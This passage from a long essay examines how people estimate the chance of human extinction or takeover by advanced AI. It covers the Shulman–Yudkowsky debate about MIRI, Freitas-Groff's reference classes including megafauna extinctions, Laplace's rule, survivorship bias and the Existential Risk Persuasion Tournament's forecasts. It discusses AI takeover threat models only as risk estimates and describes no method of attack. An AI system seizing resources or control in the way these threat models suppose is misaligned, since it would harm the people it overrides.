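MIRI was asking for money, and Shulman said that donors needed an estimate because they could instead pay for work on engineered diseases, research into which causes matter most, or an investment fund to be spent when better opportunities arose. Yudkowsky replied that donors could compare the options without an absolute figure by asking which was most likely to lead to an acceptable outcome. He thought it was a desperate gamble to try to prevent engineered diseases while hoping that somebody else would deal with AI.

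He was right about some choices. Suppose a donor has already decided to spend $1,000 on reducing the danger from AI, and one group would reduce it three times as much as another with that money. She can choose between them without knowing whether the reductions are 3 in a million and 1 in a million or a thousand times larger. But "three times as much" is a claim about probabilities, which heroic epistemology doesn't provide a way to estimate. She also needs to know the absolute size of the reductions to compare AI with malaria, where a charity can report deaths prevented per dollar.

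The figure didn't have to be high for MIRI to be worthwhile. Shulman noted that governments had spent over $100 million on tracking asteroids, when the risk of a dinosaur-killing impact was around 1 in 100 million a year. If that money removed the whole risk for a century, it bought a one-in-a-million reduction. At the same price, a 10% reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth $10 trillion. Shulman put MIRI's contribution below 10% and objected to the word "medium", but he was still glad that the institute existed.

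Shulman also suspected that motivation had affected Yudkowsky's estimate. He remembered Yudkowsky saying, when asked about his chances, that he needed to believe in success to do productive work. Yudkowsky strongly denied this and said he would never knowingly hold a false belief. At Shulman's suggestion, Yudkowsky asked Anna Salamon, who had helped start the Center for Applied Rationality, an offshoot of MIRI, and then asked her to post her reply in the thread.

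Salamon had never heard him endorse believing something false. She did recall him saying more than once something like it would be hard to do first-rate research on such problems while giving them a 1% chance. He had avoided giving estimates in many settings, and had sometimes discouraged other people from discussing them. Once, in New York, he had seemed a little defensive, though she credited him with noticing it and trying to correct for it. She had held back herself because she feared damaging his motivation. She added that she, Shulman and Vassar had talked about this before, so nobody should count them as independent witnesses.

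Yudkowsky said such questions annoyed him because they wasted effort and forced him to look arrogant. That may well be true, and Salamon accepted that his annoyance was easy to misread. But she described a practical problem that doesn't depend on his motives. If colleagues avoid asking for a number because the question might discourage the person doing the work, they lose a chance to correct his estimate, and donors hear only from people who are willing to speak.

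### The dialogue with Pat Modesto

Yudkowsky (2017) returned to the argument in *Hero Licensing*, an imaginary dialogue he mostly wrote in 2014. It is set in 2010, when he was beginning his Harry Potter story. A sceptic called Pat Modesto questions the Yudkowsky of that year, and a masked stranger, plainly the Yudkowsky of 2014, reveals what will happen. The story will become the most reviewed of over 500,000 Harry Potter fan works on its site, and will lead a gold medallist from the Mathematical Olympiad to attend several MIRI workshops. The younger Yudkowsky gives an outcome at least that good a 10% chance, while Pat thinks 0.1% would be generous.

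Pat starts with the 500,000 stories, then removes 90% as rubbish and 90% of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. Pat thinks Yudkowsky might reach the top tenth of those, which gives him a 1 in 500 chance of being the best. Pat halves this to 1 in 1,000 to allow for better stories on other sites. The stranger is sad about this, because he would love to live in a world with a thousand other stories as good. He thinks the filters let through far too many competitors, since almost no authors were trying to write characters who reason well.

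Yudkowsky bases his 10% on hypothetical bets. He would stake $1 to win $20 if the novel succeeded, and he would begin to feel nervous about staking $4 to win $1 if it failed. The geometric mean of 20 and 4 gives odds of roughly 9 to 1 against success. In terms of de Finetti's tickets, he would buy a dollar ticket on success at about 5 cents and sell one at about 20 cents. His credence was imprecise, and 10% is a reasonable figure from the middle of the range. Someone who can do this for a novel could try it for Friendly AI, even if the range were much wider.

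When Pat asks for evidence that he can write so well, Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that Pat wants proof of status before allowing him to try. Pat is scandalised to learn that Yudkowsky has read only the first three Harry Potter books properly. The stranger sees this reaction as an example of how people confuse respect for a field with the knowledge needed to succeed in it. Pat then multiplies chances for four of the factors Yudkowsky considers important and gets 5%. Yudkowsky repeats his usual objections to multiplying probabilities across stages, and adds that a writer who runs into trouble can try harder or repair the damage.

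The dialogue shows well how a critic can reach a low probability through reasonable-sounding steps. It is a poor test of the two forecasts, because Yudkowsky wrote both after he knew the result. If both had existed in 2010, the story's success would favour the 10% forecast over the 0.1% one by a factor of 100. The stranger even says that his younger self wouldn't have thought in those terms in advance and would later worry about hindsight. Shulman had raised the same problem in 2013. He asked Yudkowsky when he had predicted the story's popularity, and said he had heard no such claims early on.

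To show that his 10% estimate is trustworthy, Yudkowsky reports a calibration test in which nine of his ten 90% ranges contained the true value. A perfectly calibrated person gets exactly nine about 39% of the time. An overconfident person whose 90% ranges are right only 70% of the time gets exactly nine about 12% of the time. The result therefore favours good calibration over this degree of overconfidence by a factor of about three, but the test covered general-knowledge questions rather than ambitious projects.

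One distinction in the dialogue counts against extending the lesson to AI. Pat compares Yudkowsky to a man who reads a few popular physics books and hopes to become the world's greatest physicist. Yudkowsky replies that many different books could beat all earlier Harry Potter fan fiction, while a physicist has to find the one true law, "an extraordinarily specific key". Friendly AI, as he described it in the 2013 thread, looks more like the physics problem because it had many fatal mistakes to avoid.

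### What happened to Quixey and MIRI

Quixey closed in 2017, after raising more than $100 million. It still got further than Yudkowsky first expected, so he had reason to revise some of his views. But Vassar had predicted that Kagan would succeed, and Yudkowsky called the matter settled in 2013. A forecaster would have scored Vassar's prediction as correct that year, but probably as wrong in 2017.

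MIRI's expectations also fell. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes a research agenda for a "relatively pessimistic scenario", in which AGI arrives soon and its technology is not much more principled than deep learning. The writer was "somewhat optimistic" that good outcomes were possible in some such scenarios. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put policy and public communication first.

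These announcements don't show that Shulman was right in 2013. The research that failed was a later programme than the one they had argued about, and nobody had attached a number to "medium". Suppose it meant 30% and Shulman's figure was 3%. Failure then had a probability of 70% on Yudkowsky's view and 97% on Shulman's, so it favours Shulman by a factor of only 1.4, or about half a bit of evidence. Success would have favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of ten.

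## Base rates proposed for surviving advanced AI

Shulman, Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about which past efforts one small institute resembled. Other people have looked for a base rate that applies to humanity as a whole. Since nobody knows of a civilisation that has built superintelligence, they use events that seem similar. Their estimates of the chance of extinction range from about 0% to about 100%, depending on which events they choose.

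### Freitas-Groff's comparison events

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 report by Zach Freitas-Groff, collects reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. He believed it was the first such collection. He wanted to give readers a starting point they could adjust as they weighed arguments about AI itself. The report won a second prize of $37,500 in Open Philanthropy's contest about its own views on AI.

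He estimated the chance of human extinction and also the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, which he called takeover. For extinction he used five classes, each containing several estimates. These are his figures for a period of fifty years:

| Comparison events | Lowest to highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
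| Known threats of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that could have seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems | 0–0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Defects in cars, drugs and meat | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

(The 0.14% must be a mistake, since no average can exceed the highest estimate in its class.)

The most familiar reference class is capable species. Bostrom has compared humanity's possible future with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff reasoned that if intelligence leads AI to seek resources and protect itself, it should have had similar effects in animals. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out shortly after humans reached them, and 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species) were lost.

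But Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape that has wiped out another species. He therefore also divided the human figure of 50% by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, and by about 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%. The same extinctions can therefore yield 50%, 6% or 0.1%, depending on which animals count as newly intelligent. Dividing by eight makes sense if superhuman AI is like an ape picked at random, but less so if AI shares the trait that made humans dangerous. Freitas-Groff accepts that humans may be the relevant case, even though they are exceptional, because they are also the most intelligent species. He also included invasive mammals. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect.

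The highest estimate for a known threat is a chance of about 1 in 90,000 per year, for bioterrorism. It comes from extrapolating from small attacks to one that kills 8 billion people. Freitas-Groff expected the figures in this class to be too low for AI. An AI could be trying to kill everyone, which is hard to do by accident.

He put little trust in the reference classes of accidents and product defects. AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and none of the distributions he fitted to the deaths passed a test of fit. It is also unclear what sort of product defect corresponds to the end of humanity. US manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, but few recalled cars have killed anyone.

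### What moves his result most

Freitas-Groff concluded that the reference classes support a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average of between 0.03% and 4%. The two averages use the same data but differ by a factor of more than 100 because the higher one is an arithmetic mean and the lower one is a geometric mean of the odds, which very low estimates pull down much further. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50% and 1 in 10,000 is 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1%.

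The arithmetic mean seems better for someone who is unsure which class applies. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will affect humans as humans affected the megafauna, and a 50% chance of extinction if it does, her overall estimate of extinction must be at least 5%. Adding more classes with tiny estimates can't bring it below 5% unless she also lowers the 10%. Another drawback of the geometric mean is that a single estimate of zero makes it zero. Freitas-Groff avoided this by replacing each zero with the next lowest value.

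His estimate also depends on his weights, which were highest for the class of capable species, lower for known threats, and far lower for everything else. Within the species class, he had to assume how fast an AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, so an AI working at the same pace would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. If time is instead measured by computation performed, an AI could fit all of human history into that period. He gave each assumption half the weight, which roughly halves what the human comparison contributes.

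The megafauna extinctions also provide some evidence about whether the speed of change matters. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62–80% of the megafauna died out, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer. This fits the worry that a sudden jump in AI capability would be more dangerous than a gradual one, although a few continents are a small sample.

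For takeover, his range is 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. Here he added a sixth class, governments and corporations, arguing that an organisation of many people is in some ways more intelligent than any one of them. These figures depend heavily on how "resources" is defined. Humans use about half of the world's land, but they and their domesticated species make up only 0.016% of its biomass.

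A high estimate for AI takeover does not necessarily mean that people lose control. Replying to comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff explained that AI could run much of the economy while humans decided what it did there. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over 10% of the future. He also said that his final estimates for extinction and takeover were higher than the report's, which he had meant only as a starting point.

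### Reference class tennis

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that society should go ahead with it. Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty alone is no reason to expect a good outcome. He imagined someone defending Cowen by putting the base rate of extinction at about 0%, since none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed humanity. Alexander then offered another base rate, about 100%, on the grounds that an intelligent species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time.

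People on LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander reports their view that "the only winning move is not to play". He did not adopt the 100% figure himself, and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%.

Both figures rest on poor comparisons. Most of the hundred inventions had no conceivable way of killing everyone, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about one that might. The dozen successions overstate the risk, because a species that gradually evolves into another disappears without anybody wiping it out.

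A reader asked Freitas-Groff about this class, suggesting that humans facing AI are more like the other human species facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths, because they would compete for more of the same resources. Freitas-Groff thought that of roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, a rate of about 6%. He didn't count species that interbred with *Homo sapiens*, and he relied on a paper that blamed climate change for most of the other extinctions. The cause of those extinctions is uncertain enough that he left the class out of his report, though it led him to give the species class more weight. Alexander and Freitas-Groff draw on much the same fossils, and arrive at 100% and 6% mainly because they disagree about what counts as one species wiping out another.

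Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but doesn't rule out using reference classes. Some classes are more plausible than others, and collecting them at least shows which ones someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. In his collection, only the megafauna class supports a chance of extinction well above 50%.

### Failed prophecies

Another popular reference class is predictions of doom. According to an early argument on LessWrong, the singularity, a sudden transformation of the world by AI, belongs with beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, none of which has ever come true. The same argument grouped cryonics with religious afterlives and alchemists' elixirs, which have an equally poor record.

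Critics replied that a slightly different description reverses the result. If cryonics is grouped with technologies that people hoped would preserve things or prolong a patient's life, many technologies in the group worked. Any new technology is meant to do something no earlier one did, so a class defined by that new feature will always have a success rate of zero. One critic pointed out that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world, and another pointed out that the belief that the future will resemble the past has also been wrong every time.

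*The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a similar comparison with religion. A commenter agreed that supernatural prophecies of apocalypse have a bad record, but thought technical warnings about AI belonged in a different category. He imagined a physicist in 1942 warning that atomic weapons were coming and could end humanity, and a doctor in January 2020 warning that a new disease could kill millions. The bomb arrived within three years and the disease did kill millions, so a sceptic who dismissed both warnings because of the prophets' record would have been wrong. These examples support taking expert warnings seriously, but neither is a correct prediction of human extinction, because neither event came close to causing it.

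A correct prediction of human extinction could not appear in any list of past predictions, because nobody would be left to record it. The record of failed prophecies would look the same whether the prophets were always foolish or some of them had been right to give a 20% chance of disaster.

### Estimating a rate from no successes

A class with no successes doesn't imply a probability of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supposed that, before any attempts, every rate of success between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then

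(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

This is the frequency of success after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, treats rates near 0 or 1 as more likely to begin with. It in effect adds half a success and half a failure, which gives (s + ½) ÷ (n + 1).

| Record | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 in 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
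| 0 in 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 12 in 12 | 93% | 96% |

The top row applies to civilisations that have built superintelligence. Its 50% comes entirely from the assumption made before seeing any evidence. The bottom row applies to Alexander's dozen successions. Even if all of them were genuine, Laplace's rule would give humanity a 7% chance of survival.

Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys prior to inventions that people could have feared would end humanity, where "success" means extinction. He tried three methods of deciding what to count as one invention. His results imply the counts below.

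| What he counted | Implied number | Chance that the next one causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Past technologies, using the share of today's emerging ones that seem threatening | 7 | 6.3% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% |
| Each threatening invention separately | 81 | 0.6% |

Every row uses the same history, but the answer changes by a factor of ten. He also calculated how high the risk per invention could be before the record became very surprising. If each of nine inventions had carried a 40% risk, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving them all. With 81 inventions, a risk of 5.5% each gives the same chance. The longer list therefore practically rules out a 40% risk from a typical threatening invention, while on the shorter list that risk is only just high enough to make the record very surprising.

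Superhuman AI could be counted as one invention or as thousands of separately deployed systems. When Freitas-Groff gave every AI company, patent or publication its own independent risk, his risk estimate from AI accidents rose by a factor of 10 to 100. He called independence unrealistic because the systems would share designs and safeguards. But the exercise shows why a count of past inventions and a count of future AI systems can't go into the same formula without first being converted to a common unit.

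Counting time causes fewer problems, as long as the forecast covers the same period. Suppose mathematicians have failed for a century to prove a conjecture. If each decade is one attempt, Laplace's rule gives the next decade an 8.3% chance of success. If each year is one attempt, the chance of success within the next ten years is 10 ÷ (100 + 1 + 10), or 9.0%.

These rules also limit how low an estimate of survival a record can support. With no successes in *n* attempts, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2). To get a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, a forecaster would need 998 comparable species or civilisations that all died. To get Yampolskiy's 1 in 100 million, she would need almost 100 million. She could reasonably use a different prior and get a smaller number, but it would come from the prior rather than from the cases.

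Other fields have large records of this kind. Suppose mathematicians have known 5,000 important theorems for an average of 200 years each and have never had to withdraw one. That is a million theorem-years without a failure, which supports an estimate of about 1 in a million for the chance that a given theorem will have to be withdrawn next year.

### Classes for "impossible" achievements

People who think survival depends on solving an "impossible" problem may prefer to ask how often such problems are solved. Laplace's rule of succession works poorly for new problems, because it gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success whether that attempt lasts a day or a decade.

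Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, which Freitas-Groff cites as a useful example of forecasting from reference classes, deals with this difficulty. Davidson was forecasting when AGI would arrive, not whether people would survive it. He replaced the 50% with a much lower opening chance, based on comparisons with other ambitious research goals. If the chance in the first year is *p*, and *n* years have passed without success, the chance for the next year is

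1 ÷ (1/p + n).

Setting *p* to ½ gives Laplace's rule again. If *p* is instead 1 in 300 and a field has failed for 70 years, the chance of success is 1 in 370 next year and 7.5% over the next thirty years, compared with 1 in 72 and 30% under Laplace's rule. Seventy years of failure have only lowered the annual chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so the forecast depends mostly on which research goals the forecaster thought comparable.

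One candidate is the rate at which mathematical conjectures are resolved. The research group AI Impacts has collected data on how long they stay open. Suppose that half were resolved within a century, at a steady rate. Each open conjecture would then have a 6.7% chance of being resolved in any given decade. If making superintelligence safe were about as hard and people had ten years to do it, their chance would also be 6.7%, which is small but far above a fraction of one per cent.

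How people compile such a list can bias this figure in either direction. A list of famous conjectures makes progress look too slow because it leaves out many easy problems, since a conjecture proved within a month seldom becomes famous. Listing famous proofs instead makes progress look too fast, because everything still unsolved is missing. A proof also differs from a safe superintelligence in that mathematicians can publish a faulty one, find the mistake and try again.

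Selection is a worse problem for lists of experts who wrongly called something impossible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande declared balloon flight impossible shortly before the Montgolfier brothers achieved it.

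People rarely tell such stories about experts who were right, such as those who rejected perpetual motion. If experts have called 1,000 things impossible and 20 of them later happened, a book about those 20 will make the experts look unreliable, though they were right 98% of the time. To estimate how often such verdicts are wrong, someone would have to collect them without knowing how they turned out.

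The stories also give equal reason to doubt people who say that nobody can make superintelligence safe and people who say that nobody can build it. Someone who feared the atomic bomb, for example, would not have been reassured to learn that Rutherford was wrong to dismiss atomic power.

### Only survivors can count

Every reference class that relies on humanity's past survival has the flaw that Bostrom and Tegmark found in the safety argument for the RHIC collider. Observers can only find themselves in a world where humanity has survived so far, even if the risk of extinction was high.

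Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that threatening inventions each carry a 0.5% risk of extinction or that they each carry a 20% risk. Humanity has survived nine of them. The chance of surviving all nine was 96% if the risk is low and 13% if it is high. If she treats survival as ordinary evidence, the probability that the risk is low rises from 50% to 88%, and the next invention carries a 2.9% risk. If survival is no evidence, because she could not have observed anything else, the probability stays at 50% and the next invention carries a 10.25% risk, about 3.5 times as high.

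An argument similar to the one for ignoring survival, which is that it looks the same to every observer in safe and dangerous worlds, would rule out much sensible reasoning. A woman who has crossed a road safely 10,000 times can conclude that it is not very dangerous, even though she could not have counted a fatal crossing. The philosopher John Leslie used the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

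On this view, the difference between the 96% and 13% probabilities of the evidence still matters. Opponents can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas nobody alive today was present for most of humanity's past dangers. If there were many civilisations and most had died out, everyone wondering about this would still live in one that survived. How to reason about one's own existence remains disputed, so a careful forecaster might use both methods and see whether her decision changes.

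The bias is weaker for some kinds of evidence. Freitas-Groff expected it to affect estimates of natural risks most, because humanity had to survive hundreds of thousands of years of asteroids and volcanoes before anyone could study them, but only a few decades of nuclear weapons. The bias also has less effect on the record of smaller disasters. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, survivors would see many that had killed a tenth or half of humanity, but they see none. The bias doesn't affect the evidence from extinct megafauna, because people can count the species that died out as easily as those that survived.

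### How to choose between classes

Members of a good reference class share the causes of the outcome, as in Venn's example of the consumptive Englishman. Grouping things by visible features works when those features go with the hidden causes. The 57 American presidential elections before 2016 gave almost no evidence about how Hillary Clinton would do as a nominee leading in the polls, because no major party had ever nominated a woman. Laplace's rule would have given her a 1 in 59 chance, since no woman had won any of those elections. Similarly, Pythagoras's views on reincarnation are not evidence about his theorem, even though the theorem belongs to the class of things he believed, most of which were false.

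By this test, the megafauna are a fairly good comparison. Humans killed them by hunting and by changing their habitats, and an AI would presumably use other methods. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all cases of a capable newcomer using an environment without regard for its neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. The analogy fails in another way, because people design AI and decide whether to release it, while mammoths had no such control over humans.

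Forecasters should also choose their reference classes before they know what estimates will result. Anyone who sets the weights afterwards can bias the average without meaning to. Freitas-Groff published his spreadsheet and invited readers to try their own weights, which lets them see how much the answer changes but doesn't remove the temptation to stop when it looks right.

The most convincing test of a reference class would be a record of successful predictions. A commenter on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* suggested gathering past cases and checking statistically which rules of thumb the data support. Forecasters could do this for questions such as whether a promising technology will transform the economy. Freitas-Groff's method gives an 18% chance of that for an invention that looked potentially transformative in advance, and about 1% for inventions in general. But no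 one can score a class on human extinction, and much of the evidence for the outside view comes from ordinary projects with many precedents. Another commenter recommended intersecting the rival classes to get a smaller and more relevant one, but for AI the intersection of "inventions" and "more intelligent successors" is empty.

No class passes all three tests, so there is good reason to treat even the 4% as a rough starting point. Freitas-Groff suggests adjusting such a figure by asking how much each argument about AI should change the odds. The arguments would have to multiply the odds by about 24,000 (nearly 15 bits of evidence) to raise a 4% chance of extinction to 99.9%, and by 2.4 billion to reach Yampolskiy's figure. A reader who allows even a 1% chance of model error could not reach either figure.

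## The forecasting tournament on human extinction

When no reference class is convincing, researchers can still ask people who have studied the dangers, or who have good forecasting records, and see whether debate brings their forecasts closer. The economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and their colleagues did this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They later formed the Forecasting Research Institute, which has published *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and several follow-ups. According to that report, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the forecasts reflect what participants believed before most of them had used a chatbot.

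### Who took part and what they were paid for

The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on questions that resolved within about two years, such as who would win a foreign election. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate from universities, companies and think tanks.

Neither group was a random sample. Readers and participants pointed out some of the biases in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. Experts also dropped out far more often (51% against 19%). In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and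 Harris, 2024), Karger described biases in the other direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy to join, and three superforecasters told him they weren't interested because they thought the experts were just wrong.

It is hard to pay people for accuracy when their forecasts can't be checked until 2100, and if humanity is extinct by then, no one will be left to check them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For short-range questions, the organisers set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For extinction, they asked each participant for a probability without paying for its accuracy, then paid for good predictions of the superforecasters' and experts' answers.

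An experiment with 1,500 members of the public provides some evidence for this second method. Karger's team paid one group for accuracy on short-run questions and another for predicting superforecasters' answers. Both groups did about equally well, and better than a third group with no incentive. But predicting superforecasters' answers helps only if those answers are accurate, and no one has shown that superforecasters are good at forecasting extinction. The published medians are based mostly on unpaid answers.

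*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by Matt Clancy, counts 59 questions in the tournament. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random subset of the 45 shorter-range ones, though some people answered all 45. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and finally each team saw what the other teams had said. People could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the explanations that teammates found most useful won cash prizes.

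### The medians, and how little they moved

These were the final median forecasts for the period up to 2100. "Catastrophe" means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years. In the rows about AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
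| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The two groups agreed closely in the last row, where forecasters could start from millions of years of data. So the experts did not give higher numbers to everything. But people who gave a high figure for AI also tended to give high figures for other man-made dangers, such as nuclear weapons and disease, which may reflect a general belief that civilisation is fragile.

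Both groups were far more optimistic than the extreme pessimists. The experts' median forecast was a 94% chance that humanity survives until 2100, and the superforecasters' was 99%, a difference of 2.7 bits. Someone who puts survival at 1 in 1,000 is about 14 bits below the experts. If that figure assumes superintelligence is built, part of the gap comes from that assumption, which the tournament's forecasts don't make.

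Four months of argument changed the forecasts little. The experts' probability of human extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the groups shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but in log-odds it shrank only from 3.7 bits to 3.0. Karger was reluctant to read much into even that, since news during the tournament could have moved the experts. Overall, he called persuasion "largely a wash".

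Participants gave mundane explanations. They argued through written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Some arguments were also poor. An expert would cite the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would stall.

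Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the stalemate may have persisted because people look for support for what they already believe, instead of weighing the evidence methodically, when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, though I don't think that pattern settles whether their explanation is right.

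Someone who honestly expects AI to advance exponentially will also make ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. Karger noted that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start.

### The same people, asked for "1 in X"

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger wondered at first whether recruiting either group had been necessary.

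In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of known probabilities. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| Outcome by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
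|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The format and the examples both changed, so the survey can't show how much each contributed. There is reason to expect that the format had some effect, because *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" may therefore be content with 0.1% on one form but feel that 1 in 1,000 is far too high on the other.

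The examples probably mattered too. When Karger's team removed the rarest ones and asked again, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger thought they may have had no feel for very small numbers, or may have meant that the risk was as low as the form allowed.

We can't conclude that the second set of answers is right. The experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's new figure of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes. Kent's estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for a 10 km asteroid impact implies a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million by 2100. For the public's new figure to cover even that danger, fewer than one in eleven such impacts could cause human extinction, and that is before counting any risk from war, disease or AI.

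Examples can also improve a guess. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She said less than 1 in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered from the data. He admitted that one success proves little, but researchers can repeat this kind of test thousands of times because the answers are known.

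By the time of that 2024 interview, the institute had not asked superforecasters or experts the "1 in X" question. One of its employees, replying to readers in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader answered that a smaller effect could still be large. If superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% estimate for AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

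Specialists' answers also depend on how a question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers about future milestones in two ways. Some gave the year by which an event would have a certain chance of having happened, such as 50%, and others gave its chance of happening within a fixed number of years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers for every prediction in the survey, so the survey team averaged them.

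If a speaker's answers shifted with the form of the question as much as the public's did, a listener who heard a chance below 1% would learn that the speaker thinks survival very unlikely, but almost nothing about how unlikely. The public's shift from 5% to 1 in 15 million is 19.6 bits, about the same distance as from a 1% chance of survival to Yampolskiy's 1 in 100 million, which is 20 bits. The public survey asked about extinction, not survival, so it doesn't show that pessimists are this inconsistent, but it is a reason to check.

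It is easy to check whether a forecaster means a very small probability. If she puts the chance of survival at 1 in 100 million, a researcher can ask her whether she really thinks survival is ten times less likely than a random newborn becoming US president. If she hesitates, she didn't mean the number literally. If she gives about the same answer as a percentage, as "1 in X" and by comparison with known events, she means what she says, though all her answers could be wrong.

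Confidence intervals don't capture this problem. For total extinction risk, the top of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval was only about twice the bottom. That interval describes how much the median might change if a different sample of superforecasters answered the same question. It leaves out each person's uncertainty and how a different question would have changed their answers.

### Gold medals and other short-range questions

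By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

The forecasters' most striking miss was about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

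Under the logarithmic score, the superforecasters' penalty is 5.4 bits and the experts' is 3.5. The result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7, which is weak evidence from a single question. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, and people remember this question because of how it came out. The forecasts about AI tended to err in the same direction, which is more serious evidence. But if one mistaken belief about the pace of AI caused several of those misses, they are closer to one mistake than to several.

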